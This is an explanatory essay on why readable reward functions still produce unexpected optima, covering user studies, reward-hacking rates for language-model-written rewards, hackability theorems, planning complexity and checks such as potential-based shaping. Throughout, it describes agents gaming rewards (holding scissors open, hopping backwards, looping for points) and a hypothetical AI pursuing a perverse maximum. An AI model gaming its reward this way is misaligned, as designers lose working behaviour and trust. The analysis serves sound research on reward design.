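In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners set the weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a small craft is meant to land between two flags. The reward is a weighted sum of eight features, and participants got a description and simplified code for each one. They also got 15 pairs of clips, each marked with the clip an expert preferred. Each time they changed a weight, they saw the return of every clip under the new weights. Six of the 11 also saw the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient.

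The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final reward. Agents trained on rewards from the group with the coefficient landed on the pad in 63% of test episodes, compared with 20% for the group without it. The standard error for the group without the coefficient was 20 percentage points. With five people and an average of 20%, a standard error that large is possible only if one person's agents landed nearly every time and the other four people's agents almost never did.

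Roughly four of five qualified practitioners wrote rewards that failed, even though they understood every term and could watch the returns change as they worked. The group had only five people, so one more success would have doubled its average. The difference between the groups was significant in a one-sided test, but results also varied widely in the group with the coefficient.

A failed landing also isn't necessarily an exploit. An agent may miss the pad because hovering earns more than landing, or because the weights make landing too hard to learn. Only the first is an error about the optimum, and the success rate doesn't distinguish the two. Participants also couldn't train an agent, because Muslimani and colleagues considered that too slow for a user study. Designers normally can train one, and most would have noticed that their agent never landed.

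### One environment or several

An older study bears on why a reward can look right and still be wrong. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) asked people to set reward weights with sliders so that a robot would follow a given path. They recruited 30 people for a version on a grid and 60 for a version with a simulated robot arm, all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The features for the arm were its distances from a person's head, the person's torso, a vase and a table.

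Participants designed rewards in two ways. In one, they looked for a single set of weights that gave the right path in every training environment (the grid version had five). In the other, they wrote a separate reward for each environment, and a program combined them. The program uses each reward as evidence of what the designer wants. It rates a possible true reward as more likely if the path produced by the designer's reward would score well under it. The robot then plans with the average of the likely true rewards.

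Writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average than writing a single reward. It also cut regret by 69.8%. Regret here is the true reward a robot loses by following the designed reward instead of the true one in environments the designer never saw. Some of this gain could have come from the program's inference rather than from how people worked, so Ratner and colleagues applied similar inference to the single rewards. That helped, but separate rewards still did significantly better. In later tests they varied the difficulty and number of the environments, and the advantage fell to 25.7% less time and 43.6% less regret. It almost disappeared when every environment contained all the features.

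In those later tests, people finished faster in easy environments, where many different weights produce the right path, but the rewards they wrote there did worse in new environments. When only a narrow range of weights works, finding it takes longer but rules out more mistakes. So a designer who gets good behaviour at the first attempt in an easy environment has learned less than it seems.

The participants were not experts, and Ratner and colleagues showed them the path to produce, so they did not have to decide what good behaviour looks like. In the arm study, they could also simulate the result of any weights they tried. The study therefore measures how well people search for weights with a simulator's help, and gives little evidence about whether they could have predicted the path from the weights.

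### High scores for movements nobody wanted

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes the humanoid that hops backwards. It reports nine high-scoring policies out of 67, all nine judged unnatural, but this count needs careful interpretation. The policies were trained on walking and crawling rewards from HumanoidBench, a collection of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot. The walking reward multiplies terms for an upright, standing posture, a forward speed close to 1 metre per second, and small control effort. The crawling reward favours a low body inside a tunnel instead of an upright one. Both rewards were written by hand and are easy to read.

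Two of the paper's authors rated clips of the policies on five-point scales for task completion and for naturalness, meaning whether the robot completed the task in the way they expected. They knew the purpose of the study but not which method had produced each clip. All nine high-scoring policies got a 1 or 2 for naturalness. The 75% threshold for a high score is apparently relative to the return of 700 that the benchmark counts as success, not to the maximum return.

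The researchers selected clips to cover a range of scores, so nine out of 67 isn't an estimate of how often high-scoring bad behaviour occurs. Nine out of nine is more informative, because no policy with a high score moved as a person would. The raters also gave low scores for completing the task itself, averaging 0.10 across the 67 clips on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with an average benchmark score of 0.33.

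The nine policies were trained on rewards written by Claude, a language model, not on the benchmark's reward. In several of the methods compared, the benchmark's reward helped determine which of Claude's rewards were kept, and Claude received the resulting scores before writing the next batch. The nine policies are therefore weak evidence about what an agent would do if it maximised the benchmark's reward directly. The two scripted policies, the backward hop and the rocking in place, matter more here because they involved no training. Someone who read that forward speed multiplies everything else would probably not have guessed that rocking in place could score well.

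The authors rated naturalness themselves, which is a smaller weakness than it might seem. They disagreed fairly often on other tasks, but on the humanoid tasks 70 of 73 ratings were the lowest possible, and the raters reported high confidence in every one. Few outsiders would call the scripted hop a normal walk. But the study lacks a forecast, because nobody asked the people who wrote the HumanoidBench rewards what they thought would score well.

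The same project tested robots that assist patients, where a bad policy could hurt someone. One policy scored well on the benchmark's reward for scratching an itch, yet at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. The benchmark's rewards for these tasks include terms for contact force, so a designer checking the list of terms might have thought they covered this danger. Watching the robot wouldn't necessarily have helped either. Raters gave the assistive tasks higher marks for completion than the benchmark did, because the camera often couldn't show whether the tool was touching its target.

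### Rewards written by language models

Language models can write dozens of rewards, which makes failures easier to count. In the program Eureka, a language model writes a batch of reward functions. The program trains an agent on each and keeps the reward that works best, which the model then revises. The *Bird's-Eye View* paper shows one round of this for a robot arm that should press a button. The model wrote eight rewards, and all eight passed an automatic check before training. The success rates of the trained agents ranged from 0% to 89%.

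Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward World Models*, report how often agents gamed rewards in 20 tasks where simulated robot hands handle objects such as scissors, kettles and pots. They count a reward as gamed if agents earn a lot from it while failing the task. Agents gamed 10.4% of the rewards from Eureka and 4.7% of those from a later program, URDP. In the scissors task, a language model's reward included a term for how far the scissors were open. The agent held them slightly open and collected reward without finishing the task.

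Rewards that taught the agent nothing useful were about twice as common, at 21.2% for Eureka and 12.6% for URDP. Gaming rates may understate how dangerous these rewards are, because an agent that learns nothing can't exploit anything. A better learning algorithm might have found exploits in some of them.

A language model, DeepSeek V3.2, wrote the rewards in both programs, and a careful person might make fewer mistakes or different ones. Yang and colleagues also had some interest in the outcome because they were proposing a method to replace Eureka and URDP, although at least two of them had worked on URDP. The rates are useful mainly as a rough indication that gamed rewards were neither rare nor the usual result.

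Simple checks before training give mixed evidence about whether such failures can be caught early. While developing their own method, the *Bird's-Eye View* researchers tested whether each new reward gave a higher score to an expert robot than to one acting at random. Almost any reward can make that distinction, and the test rejected none of roughly 600, so they dropped it. Yang and colleagues used a harder comparison. People operated a real robot by remote control, producing 25 successful and 25 failed attempts at each of three tasks. Rewards that a language model had written in one go, with no feedback from training, scored the successful attempt higher in only 54% of pairs on average, so they could barely distinguish success from a serious attempt that failed.

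Similarity to a trusted reward was no better a guide to performance. *Bird's-Eye View* measured the distance between each method's best rewards and the benchmark's own, after removing differences that can't change the optimum. Across the robot-arm tasks and a few simpler movement tasks, this distance had almost no correlation with how well the trained agents did. The comparison used only situations that a competent policy visits, so it would miss differences in how the rewards treat more unusual behaviour.

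One experiment by Yang and colleagues comes close to testing foresight, though with a language model in place of a human designer. Their method first used about 4,200 training runs on 14 tasks to estimate which reward terms affect success. A language model then wrote rewards for six new tasks, leaving out terms that the estimates marked as irrelevant, and agents trained on these rewards succeeded 85% of the time on average. When the model instead had to use the task description and a list of what the robot could observe to predict which terms would matter, average success fell to 9%. Yang and colleagues think its guesses removed useful terms and kept misleading ones. The model was predicting which terms would help rather than what the agent would do, and people might well have done better.

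## Why understanding every term does not reveal the optimum

The practitioners in these studies understood the terms of the rewards they were judging or tuning, so misreading probably explains few of their errors. Researchers have proposed other explanations: a reward may leave out something that matters, it may rank some pair of policies wrongly, its optimum may take too much calculation to find, or the designer may never think of the behaviour that scores best. Some of these explanations have more support than others, and some imply less about the optimum than they seem to.

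### Quantities the reward leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a designer who cares about several attributes of the world but can mention only some of them in the reward. The designer always prefers more of each attribute, but all the attributes draw on a shared, limited resource, such as time, money or attention. Each attribute also has a minimum level. The reward rises with every attribute it mentions, and the optimiser keeps increasing the reward until it reaches the highest value available.

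Under these assumptions, if the optimiser settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the reward ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly, use the freed resources on an attribute that the reward includes, and score higher, so it would not yet have reached its highest score.

Suppose an engineer has 10 units of effort to divide among a vehicle's speed, comfort and safety. The vehicle's true value is √speed + √comfort + √safety, so each extra unit spent on an attribute adds less than the one before. The reward is √speed + √comfort. The table shows an optimiser that starts with most of the effort in safety and gradually moves it to speed and comfort.

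| Speed | Comfort | Safety | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.83 |
| 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.65 | 5.48 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 1 | 4.24 | 5.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 4.47 | 4.47 |

The reward increases with each row of the table. The true value rises until the split is even and then falls below its starting value, so an engineer who checked the vehicle early on would have seen it improving. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same rise and fall in a content recommendation example. Their designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the well-being of the community, but rewards only the first two.

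The harm from omitting safety depends on what the designer values. If the true value were speed plus comfort plus safety, every way of dividing the 10 units would be worth 10, and ignoring safety would lose nothing. If √safety counted a tenth as much as √speed and √comfort, the best split would be worth 4.48, hardly more than the 4.47 the optimiser achieves. As Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out, an attribute at its minimum isn't necessarily a bad outcome.

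They prove a stronger theorem for attributes that can fall a long way. If the floor of an omitted attribute is deep enough, optimisation eventually takes the true value below any given level, however low, whichever attributes the reward includes. This holds exactly when, for every amount, the possible states worth at least that amount form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns or rising costs can produce this condition.

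The vehicle example can't illustrate this theorem, because safety can't fall below zero, which limits the loss. Suppose instead that safety can be negative, which could mean adding new hazards to the vehicle. Suppose also that each attribute at level s contributes −2^(−s) to the true value. An even split then has a true value of about −0.3. If the floor for safety is −5, the optimiser puts 7.5 units each into speed and comfort, and the true value is about −32. With a floor of −10, the true value is about −1,024.

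Some of the earlier failures fit this account. The moon lander's reward left out its speed of descent, and braking used up steps that the lander could have spent near the ground, where the reward was high. The CoastRunners score left out finishing the race, and circling took time away from racing. But people can redescribe almost any exploit afterwards as the neglect of some attribute, such as which way up a brick is or who does the fighting in a StarCraft battle. The account would be more impressive if someone had used it to forecast an exploit.

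The theorem gives a designer some help with forecasting. If the designer knows that something important is missing from the reward and competes for resources with what the reward mentions, they should expect a strong optimiser to sacrifice it. This requires thinking of the missing attribute, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that nobody can list everything they care about. The theorem also doesn't predict the specific behaviour, so a designer could use it to foresee that the vehicle will be unsafe, but not whether it will have bad brakes or no seat belts.

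The proposed remedies also depend on information that the reward lacks. If the optimiser can hold every omitted attribute constant, a suitably chosen reward can only improve the true value, but someone has to specify what to hold constant. Alternatively, the designer can reward the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resources, let the optimiser work for a short time, and then choose again. In the vehicle example, the designer would stop moving effort out of safety once the split was even. The designer must therefore be able to see the true value of each attribute as it changes.

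Adding a term can be as harmful as leaving one out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines rewards that give some credit for an instrumental goal, which is a step toward what the designer wants. In its main example, reaching the final goal earns a large reward M, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before trying again. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal can average M/20 per step. If reaching the final goal and waiting to try again takes, say, 1,000 steps, repeating that cycle earns only about M/1,000 per step, so the optimal policy is to stay at the instrumental goal and never reach the final one.

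A reader might well think a term worth a twentieth of the main reward is too small to matter, and it would be if a trip took fewer than about 20 steps. The Hungry-Thirsty agent that stays at the water is an example of the same problem.

### Pairs of policies that the reward ranks wrongly

Skalse, Howe and colleagues ask a more general question in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), namely when it is possible for an improvement under a proxy to be a loss under the true reward. They call two reward functions hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

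J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the proxy reward and the true reward. The two rewards are unhackable if no change of policy raises J₁ while lowering J₂.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose its owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable, provided the robot never leaves to chance whether it cleans a room. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which the owner prefers.

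Small changes in what the owner wants can make a safe proxy hackable. Suppose the proxy gives a robot 1 for each room it cleans, while the owner values cleaning the attic at 1, the bedroom at 1.5 and the kitchen at 2. This proxy is unhackable. If the owner instead values the kitchen at 3, the proxy becomes hackable, because it still favours cleaning the attic and bedroom over cleaning the kitchen alone, while the owner now prefers the kitchen (3 against 2.5). The proxy is the same in both cases, so someone who studied only the proxy could not tell them apart.

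Agents in training usually act with some randomness, which makes unhackable proxies much rarer. The proxy that ignores the kitchen was unhackable for an owner who values all rooms equally, but it becomes hackable once policies can be random. A policy that always cleans the attic and nothing else has a proxy return and a true return of 1. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time has a proxy return of 0.9 and a true return of 1.9. The first policy scores higher on the proxy, but the owner prefers the second.

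Skalse and colleagues' first theorem generalises this to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that at least one policy stays in the set however its action probabilities are slightly changed. On such a set, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. The theorem covers the set of all policies that choose actions by fixed probabilities. It also covers the set of policies within any small margin of the highest return, so ignoring poor policies doesn't avoid the problem.

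The theorem holds because return is a sum of rewards weighted by visits. Suppose the true reward is 1 for each visit to place X or place Y, while the proxy reward is 1 for X and 0.9 for Y. A policy change that adds one visit to X and removes 1.05 visits to Y raises the proxy return by 0.055 and lowers the true return by 0.05. Unless the two rewards rank all policies identically, some small change of this kind exists, and a rich enough set of policies includes it.

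Finite sets of policies are less restrictive. In an environment with finitely many situations and actions, one such set contains all deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same situation. Skalse and colleagues' second theorem states that, on a finite set of policies, any reward has an unhackable proxy that neither ranks the policies exactly as the reward does nor gives them all the same return. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof also requires that the policies' visit counts, treated as points in space, do not all lie on one straight line.

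The simplest counterexample to the original statement is a set of two policies, since two points always lie on a line. A proxy can only rank the two policies as the true reward does, reverse them or tie them, and none of these gives the kind of proxy the theorem promises. With three or more policies that don't all lie on one line, one can gradually change the true reward until some pair of policies ties while others still differ, which loses a distinction without reversing any. The correction is minor, and according to the 2026 paper, the extra condition is easy to satisfy in practice.

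Knowing that a safe proxy exists doesn't help a designer much in writing one. The proof starts from the true reward, which the designer can't write down, and it doesn't make the proxy shorter or easier to read. Safe proxies can also be scarce. Skalse and colleagues analyze an environment with two situations, two actions and four deterministic policies. Whenever a reward strictly ranks these policies, only two of the six pairs can be made to tie without all four tying.

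These theorems apply to both a one-line reward and a neural network, but they are weaker evidence about optima than they first appear. Two rewards are hackable if they disagree about even one pair of policies, including a pair that training would never produce. The owner who values the kitchen at 3 and the robot that earns 1 per room have hackable rewards, yet the robot's best policy is to clean all three rooms, which is what the owner wants. The disagreement would matter if, for instance, the battery lasted long enough to clean either the kitchen or the two other rooms, but not all three.

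Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and that their definition may be too strict. It counts disagreements in which a policy has a low proxy return and a high true return, even if training is very unlikely to find that policy. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. The definition also ignores the size of a disagreement, so a loss of 0.05 counts as much as a loss of 5,000. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter in practice. Skalse and colleagues do cite an experiment in which optimising hand-made proxies led to hacking in 5 of 9 settings.

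A designer's false belief about the environment can reverse rankings in the same way. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a version of the first theorem for such beliefs, and also calculates how much small errors can reduce the return. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step, and one of its two actions has a 1% chance of permanently ending that income each time the agent takes it. With a discount factor of 0.99, always choosing the safe action is worth 100 points and always choosing the risky one about 50. A designer who confuses the two actions is wrong about each probability by at most one percentage point, but recommends a policy worth about half as much as the best one. With a discount factor of 0.9, the same confusion reduces the return by less than a tenth.

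### When finding the optimum means solving the task

Instead of relying on general theorems, a designer could try to calculate the best policy for a particular reward and environment. Computer scientists have studied how much computation this takes. They usually model the task as a Markov decision problem, which consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, the probability of each next situation given the current one and the action, and a reward or cost for each action.

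If the designer can list all of this in a table, a computer can find the optimum efficiently. An environment with 100 situations and two actions has 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, about 10³⁰, but the computer doesn't have to compare them one by one. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (2013) explain in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* that linear programming, a standard method for optimising under constraints, finds the best policy in polynomial time. The number of calculations therefore grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the table.

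Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that using many processors at once probably can't greatly speed up finding the best policy in general, but that it can when each action has only one possible outcome. Finding the best policy becomes much harder when the agent can't see everything, as with a robot that has one camera. The problem is then PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Researchers expect such problems to take more than polynomial time.

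Finding the optimum can require calculation even in a very small environment. In *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk describe an agent that wants to build a sand castle. It can try to dig a moat, which works half the time, or try to build the castle, which works half the time with a moat and a quarter of the time without one. If building fails when there is a moat, the moat collapses half the time. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for every action until the castle is built, which is an easy reward to understand.

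The best policy is never to dig a moat, even though having one doubles the chance that an attempt to build succeeds. An agent that ignores the moat and keeps trying to build needs four actions on average. For an agent that always digs when it has no moat, let A be the average number of actions needed without a moat and B the number needed with one. Digging takes two attempts on average, so A = 2 + B. Building with a moat gives B = 1 + B/4 + A/4, because a quarter of attempts fail and leave the moat standing while another quarter fail and destroy it. These equations give B = 3 and A = 5, so digging first takes one more action on average than ignoring the moat. If digging always worked, A would be 3.5 and digging first would be best.

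The sand castle has four situations, one for each combination of two yes-or-no facts (whether there is a moat and whether there is a castle). Real environments have far more facts, and each added fact doubles the number of situations. Thirty facts give about a billion situations, and a full table covering every pair of them would need about a billion billion entries for each action. Designers therefore describe environments more compactly, with rules for how each action changes each fact. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), a survey, explains that such a description can be exponentially smaller than the table, which dramatically affects worst-case difficulty.

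Littman's *Probabilistic Propositional Planning* (1997) proves that, for compact descriptions, deciding whether any plan reaches a goal with sufficient probability is EXPTIME-complete. Every known method takes exponential time on the hardest cases, and no polynomial-time method can exist. If plans may take only a polynomial number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete. The survey reports that planning from a compact description is PSPACE-complete even when the outcome of every action is certain. The abstract of *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* also states that the best policy provably cannot be computed in polynomial time when the description is succinct enough. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk note that the only successful plans may themselves be exponentially long.

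A reward and an environment can both be short and clear even when their optimum is infeasible to find. The reward can be as simple as 1 for reaching the goal, because the difficulty comes from how the environment's rules combine. Someone can check each rule separately and still have no practical way to work out what a long sequence of actions will achieve.

A designer who understands every term of a reward function may still be unable to predict what kind of behaviour it favours, let alone the exact actions. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for doing its task, or 2 points for setting 200 switches so that 850 conditions all hold, where each condition concerns three of the switches. If some setting satisfies every condition, the reward has an exploit, and the best policy is to ignore the task and set the switches; otherwise, the best policy is to do the task. Deciding whether such a setting exists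 is a standard problem called Boolean satisfiability, and no known method solves every large case quickly, so the designer may not be able to tell which policy is best.

These are worst-case results, so they don't imply that an ordinary reward is hard to analyse. A problem that is complete for a class has some cases as hard as anything in that class, but most of its cases, or most that people care about, can still be easy. Littman and colleagues also note that Markov decision problems are not all equally difficult. Finding the bicycle exploit takes one comparison between a straight road and a circle. Finding the boat's optimum took a few lines of arithmetic, even though the general problem of planning from compact rules is intractable. Nobody has shown that the environments used in training tend to contain puzzles like the switches.

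The designer may also not need to find the optimum. One bad behaviour that scores higher than the intended one is enough to show that a reward is faulty, even if another behaviour scores higher still. Testing a suggested behaviour is usually easy, since a simulator can run it many times and average the results. Showing that the intended behaviour is best is much harder, because it requires ruling out every alternative. The complexity results therefore give more reason to doubt a designer who declares a reward safe than one who claims to have found an exploit.

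The same limits apply to the learning algorithm. If no feasible calculation can find the right setting of the 200 switches, the robot probably won't find it either, and will do its task instead. The dangerous optima are the ones a computer can find in millions of trials but a person can't find by reading the reward function. Complexity theory doesn't identify them, because it describes how difficulty grows with the size of a problem and doesn't compare an hour of human thought with a week of training.

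### Behaviour the designer never considers

Sometimes a designer never thinks of a behaviour, even though they could easily work out that it scores well. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* describes this problem for hypothetical AI systems much more capable than today's. Its example is an AI whose goal is to produce smiles. The programmer expects it to make people happy, because happy people smile. But the AI could produce far more smiles by turning all the matter it can reach into microscopic smiley faces.

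The entry states the problem semi-formally. U is the goal given to the AI, which corresponds to the reward, and V is what the programmer really values. The programmer considers a set of options Π_N, while the AI searches a set Π_M that contains options the programmer never considered:

π₁ = the option in Π_N with the highest expected U

π₀ = the option in Π_M with the highest expected U

expected V of π₀ ≪ expected V of π₁

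The programmer correctly works out that π₁ is the best option in Π_N and correctly judges it to be good, but wrongly concludes that the AI will choose it. Reading the reward more carefully doesn't help, because the programmer already understands U and has ranked those options correctly.

Arbital describes a 2009 talk in which the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximise its gains in compressing sensory data. He thought this would lead it to do science and create art, since both reveal patterns. During questions, Yudkowsky suggested a different optimum, in which the AI builds devices that encrypt long runs of ones or zeros and later reveal the key. The data would look random until the key arrived and would then compress almost to nothing. Nobody has trained a system to test either prediction, so Yudkowsky's optimum remains a theoretical argument.

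Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative* suggests why people might make this mistake systematically. People looking for ways to achieve something look for ways they would accept. Someone trying to open a stuck jar, for example, never thinks of dynamite. If designers look for ways to earn a reward like this, they will mostly find behaviour they would be happy to see. People may also overlook strange options, even harmless ones, because such options break generalisations that usually hold. Most problems are not solved with microscopic objects, so someone looking for ways to produce smiles doesn't think of using them.

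*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* gives an example from biology. Some early biologists argued that when natural selection favours groups with small populations, individuals will evolve to restrain their own breeding. When researchers imposed this kind of selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females. When such selection is strong, cannibals leave more descendants than individuals who restrain their breeding. According to the essay, the biologists found this solution so unappealing that it never occurred to them. This is a better test than the compression example because an experiment revealed the answer, but the explanation of why the biologists missed it is still a guess.

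Arbital raises an obvious objection to its own argument. Chess players regularly foresee moves they would hate their opponents to make. If people could think only of options they liked, they couldn't do this, so the argument seems to prove too much.

Seeing a problem from someone else's point of view may take a deliberate step. Chess players learn to take it because they know they have an opponent, but a designer who thinks warmly of an AI system may not. People may also find some goals much easier to adopt than others. They can easily imagine an opponent who wants to win or an AI that hates people, but they struggle to imagine wanting smiles and nothing else, because no person has ever wanted that.

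The NetHack competition fits this reply, because the entrants who planned to camp near the surface were competing for the score and so had good reason to look at the game from the optimiser's point of view. The brick-stacking reward shows that designers can take this view and still miss an exploit. Its designers apparently ruled out holding the brick in the air but not flipping it over.

*Missing the weird alternative* also describes a simpler mistake, mistaking a behaviour that increases reward for the one that maximises it. Someone notices that making people happy produces smiles and concludes that an AI rewarded for smiles will make people happy. The observation shows only that making people happy produces more smiles than doing nothing. The conclusion requires that no other behaviour produces more smiles, and someone who doesn't notice this requirement has no reason to look for such a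 behaviour. According to Arbital, people who overlook alternatives do seem not to have searched for them at all.

Yudkowsky, in *Edge instantiation*, offers a hypothesis about what the missing options look like. He expects the optimum of most goals that people might write down to lie at an extreme that strikes people as weird. The vehicle with no effort spent on safety is one such extreme. There is also a mathematical reason to expect extremes, because return is a weighted sum of visits, and its maximum can always be found at a corner of the set of possible visit counts. But a corner can also be ordinary behavior that the designer wanted, such as cleaning every room or driving straight to a goal.

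Yudkowsky also expects the problem to be hard to patch. *Unforeseen maximum* explains that if a programmer penalises one bad option, the next-best option is often similar and also bad. The brick reward illustrates this too. But the StarCraft researchers apparently stopped the handover to the computer player, so patches don't always fail.

Arbital's explanations are armchair psychology. It calls them "psychologized", describes its historical cases as alleged, and cites no experiments. People can also misjudge a reward without failing to imagine anything. In the Hungry-Thirsty study, the practitioners' main difficulty seems to have been adding up rewards. With the flipped brick, by contrast, the difficulty was thinking of the move, since anyone can work out its reward in a few seconds once someone suggests turning the brick over.

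## Checks that can be done on paper

The practitioners who misjudged rewards for Hungry-Thirsty mostly had trouble adding up rewards over an episode. A designer can do these sums by hand for a few behaviours, and four kinds are worth doing before training. Looking for loops should come first, because an agent that can forever repeat a loop with a net gain in reward may ignore every other option the designer compares.

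### Loops that pay

A reward function rewards loops if the agent can return to where it started with more reward than it had. For example, a robot might have the same kind of reward as the bicycle that rode in circles, where it earns 1 point for each metre it moves towards a goal and loses none for moving away. It would then gain 1 point every time it moved one metre in and one metre back out.

A penalty on every step doesn't necessarily stop an agent from looping to collect reward. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives an example in which a row of four places leads to a goal worth 100 points and each step loses 1 point. The designer adds 3 points for each step toward the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so going back and forth earns 1 point every two steps. With unlimited time and no discounting, the agent earns more by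 never reaching the goal.

Discounting gives a loop a finite value, which the designer can compare with the value of finishing. If a lap takes L steps and is worth c, repeating it forever is worth c/(1 − γᴸ). For the robot, with a discount factor of 0.99 and one metre per step, this comes to about 50. Going straight to a goal 1,000 metres away is worth about 100, so a designer who compared only these two behaviours would wrongly conclude that the loop was harmless. A robot one metre short of the goal can earn 1 point by arriving, or about 49.75 by stepping back and forward forever. Its best policy is therefore to approach the goal but never reach it, unless arriving carries a bonus of at least about 49.

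The designer can look for loops by asking, for each term of the reward, what would let the agent earn it twice. This would catch the boat race and StarCraft shield exploits if the designer knew that targets return and shields regrow. It wouldn't catch an exploit that involves no repetition, such as flipping the brick.

### Shaping terms that can't change the optimum

For shaping terms, there is a formula that makes the search for loops unnecessary. The designer gives each state a number Φ, called its potential, which might be minus the distance to the goal. The shaping term for each move is then

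F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

Over an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens with every later state. This telescoping leaves only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) after T steps. If the episode never ends, γ is below 1, and Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows. Every policy that starts in the same state then gets the same extra return, −Φ(s₀), so the shaping can't change which policy is best.

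Suppose the robot starts 40 metres from the goal and its potential is minus the distance. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no time limit, its discounted shaping rewards add up to 40 whether it goes straight to the goal, circles or stands still. Standing still, for example, earns 0.4 per step before discounting, which adds up to 40 after discounting. As Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, individual moves around a loop can therefore earn positive shaping rewards. But no policy can raise its total shaping reward by looping.

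The γ in the formula matters because, as *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, plain differences telescope only without discounting. If the robot earns 1 point per metre in and loses 1 per metre out, a lap of one metre in and one metre back out is worth 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 at a discount factor of 0.99, because the later penalty is discounted.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding a shaping term of this form preserves the optimal policies. They also proved that a term of any other form may lead to worse policies unless one assumes more about the environment. A bonus of another form may still be safe in a particular game.

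Without discounting, according to Klassen, the theorem also requires that every policy eventually reach a final state that the agent can't leave and where it earns nothing more. Klassen also observes that shaping shifts the value of every policy by the same amount from a given state. Nearly optimal policies therefore stay nearly optimal, which is useful because training often stops short of the optimum.

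The potentials don't have to be accurate. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this when it takes potentials from a model that interprets images and text. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora explains that an agent that receives the shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with the potentials as its estimates of how good each state is. Inaccurate potentials therefore have the same effect as inaccurate starting estimates, which may slow learning but don't change what the agent is trying to learn.

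Episodes that end need more care, because the leftover γᵀΦ(s_T) then depends on where the agent stops. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two exits, one worth 100 and the other worth nothing. The designer mistakenly gives the good exit a potential of 10 and the worthless one a potential of 1,000, and the state before them has a potential of 0. Entering the good exit then earns 100 + 10γ and entering the worthless one earns 1,000γ, so the agent should choose the worthless exit whenever γ is above about 0.1.

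Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero at whatever state an episode stops in, even an ordinary state where a time limit interrupts the agent. The same state keeps its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. Designers have a reason to skip this remedy. If the only unshaped reward is for reaching the goal, all episodes that miss the goal from a given start get the same return, however close they came. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) leaves the final potentials in place for this reason, giving up the guarantee in order to speed up learning.

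A reward called "potential-based" can still be unsafe. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts that researchers published a method for converting any reward into potential-based form, and others later showed that the conversion could change the optimal policy. The designer should check the formula in the code, especially at the end of an episode. If the potentials change during training, the code must also pair them correctly. Bahrpeyma warns that the sum no longer telescopes if a program updates the potential of the next state in a stored move but keeps the old potential of the state before it.

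### How much risk a reward makes worthwhile

The designer can calculate how likely a disaster must be before the agent scores higher by not trying. Suppose a car earns 1 point for each completed trip, −20 for a crash and 0 for staying parked. If it crashes with probability q, a trip is worth (1 − q) − 20q, or 1 − 21q, on average. Driving therefore scores higher than parking when the crash probability is below 1 in 21. At exactly 1 in 21, the reward's indifference point, the two score the same.

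Even with a crash penalty twenty times the reward for a successful trip, this reward function favours driving for a car that crashes on one trip in 22. If the designer will tolerate only one crash in a million trips, the penalty has to be 999,999 times the reward, because there are 999,999 successful trips for each crash.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, turn this into a general test. The designer picks an outcome that the agent can get for certain, usually by doing nothing, and a gamble that ends either well or badly. The indifference point is the probability of success p that satisfies

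G(certain) = p × G(good) + (1 − p) × G(bad)

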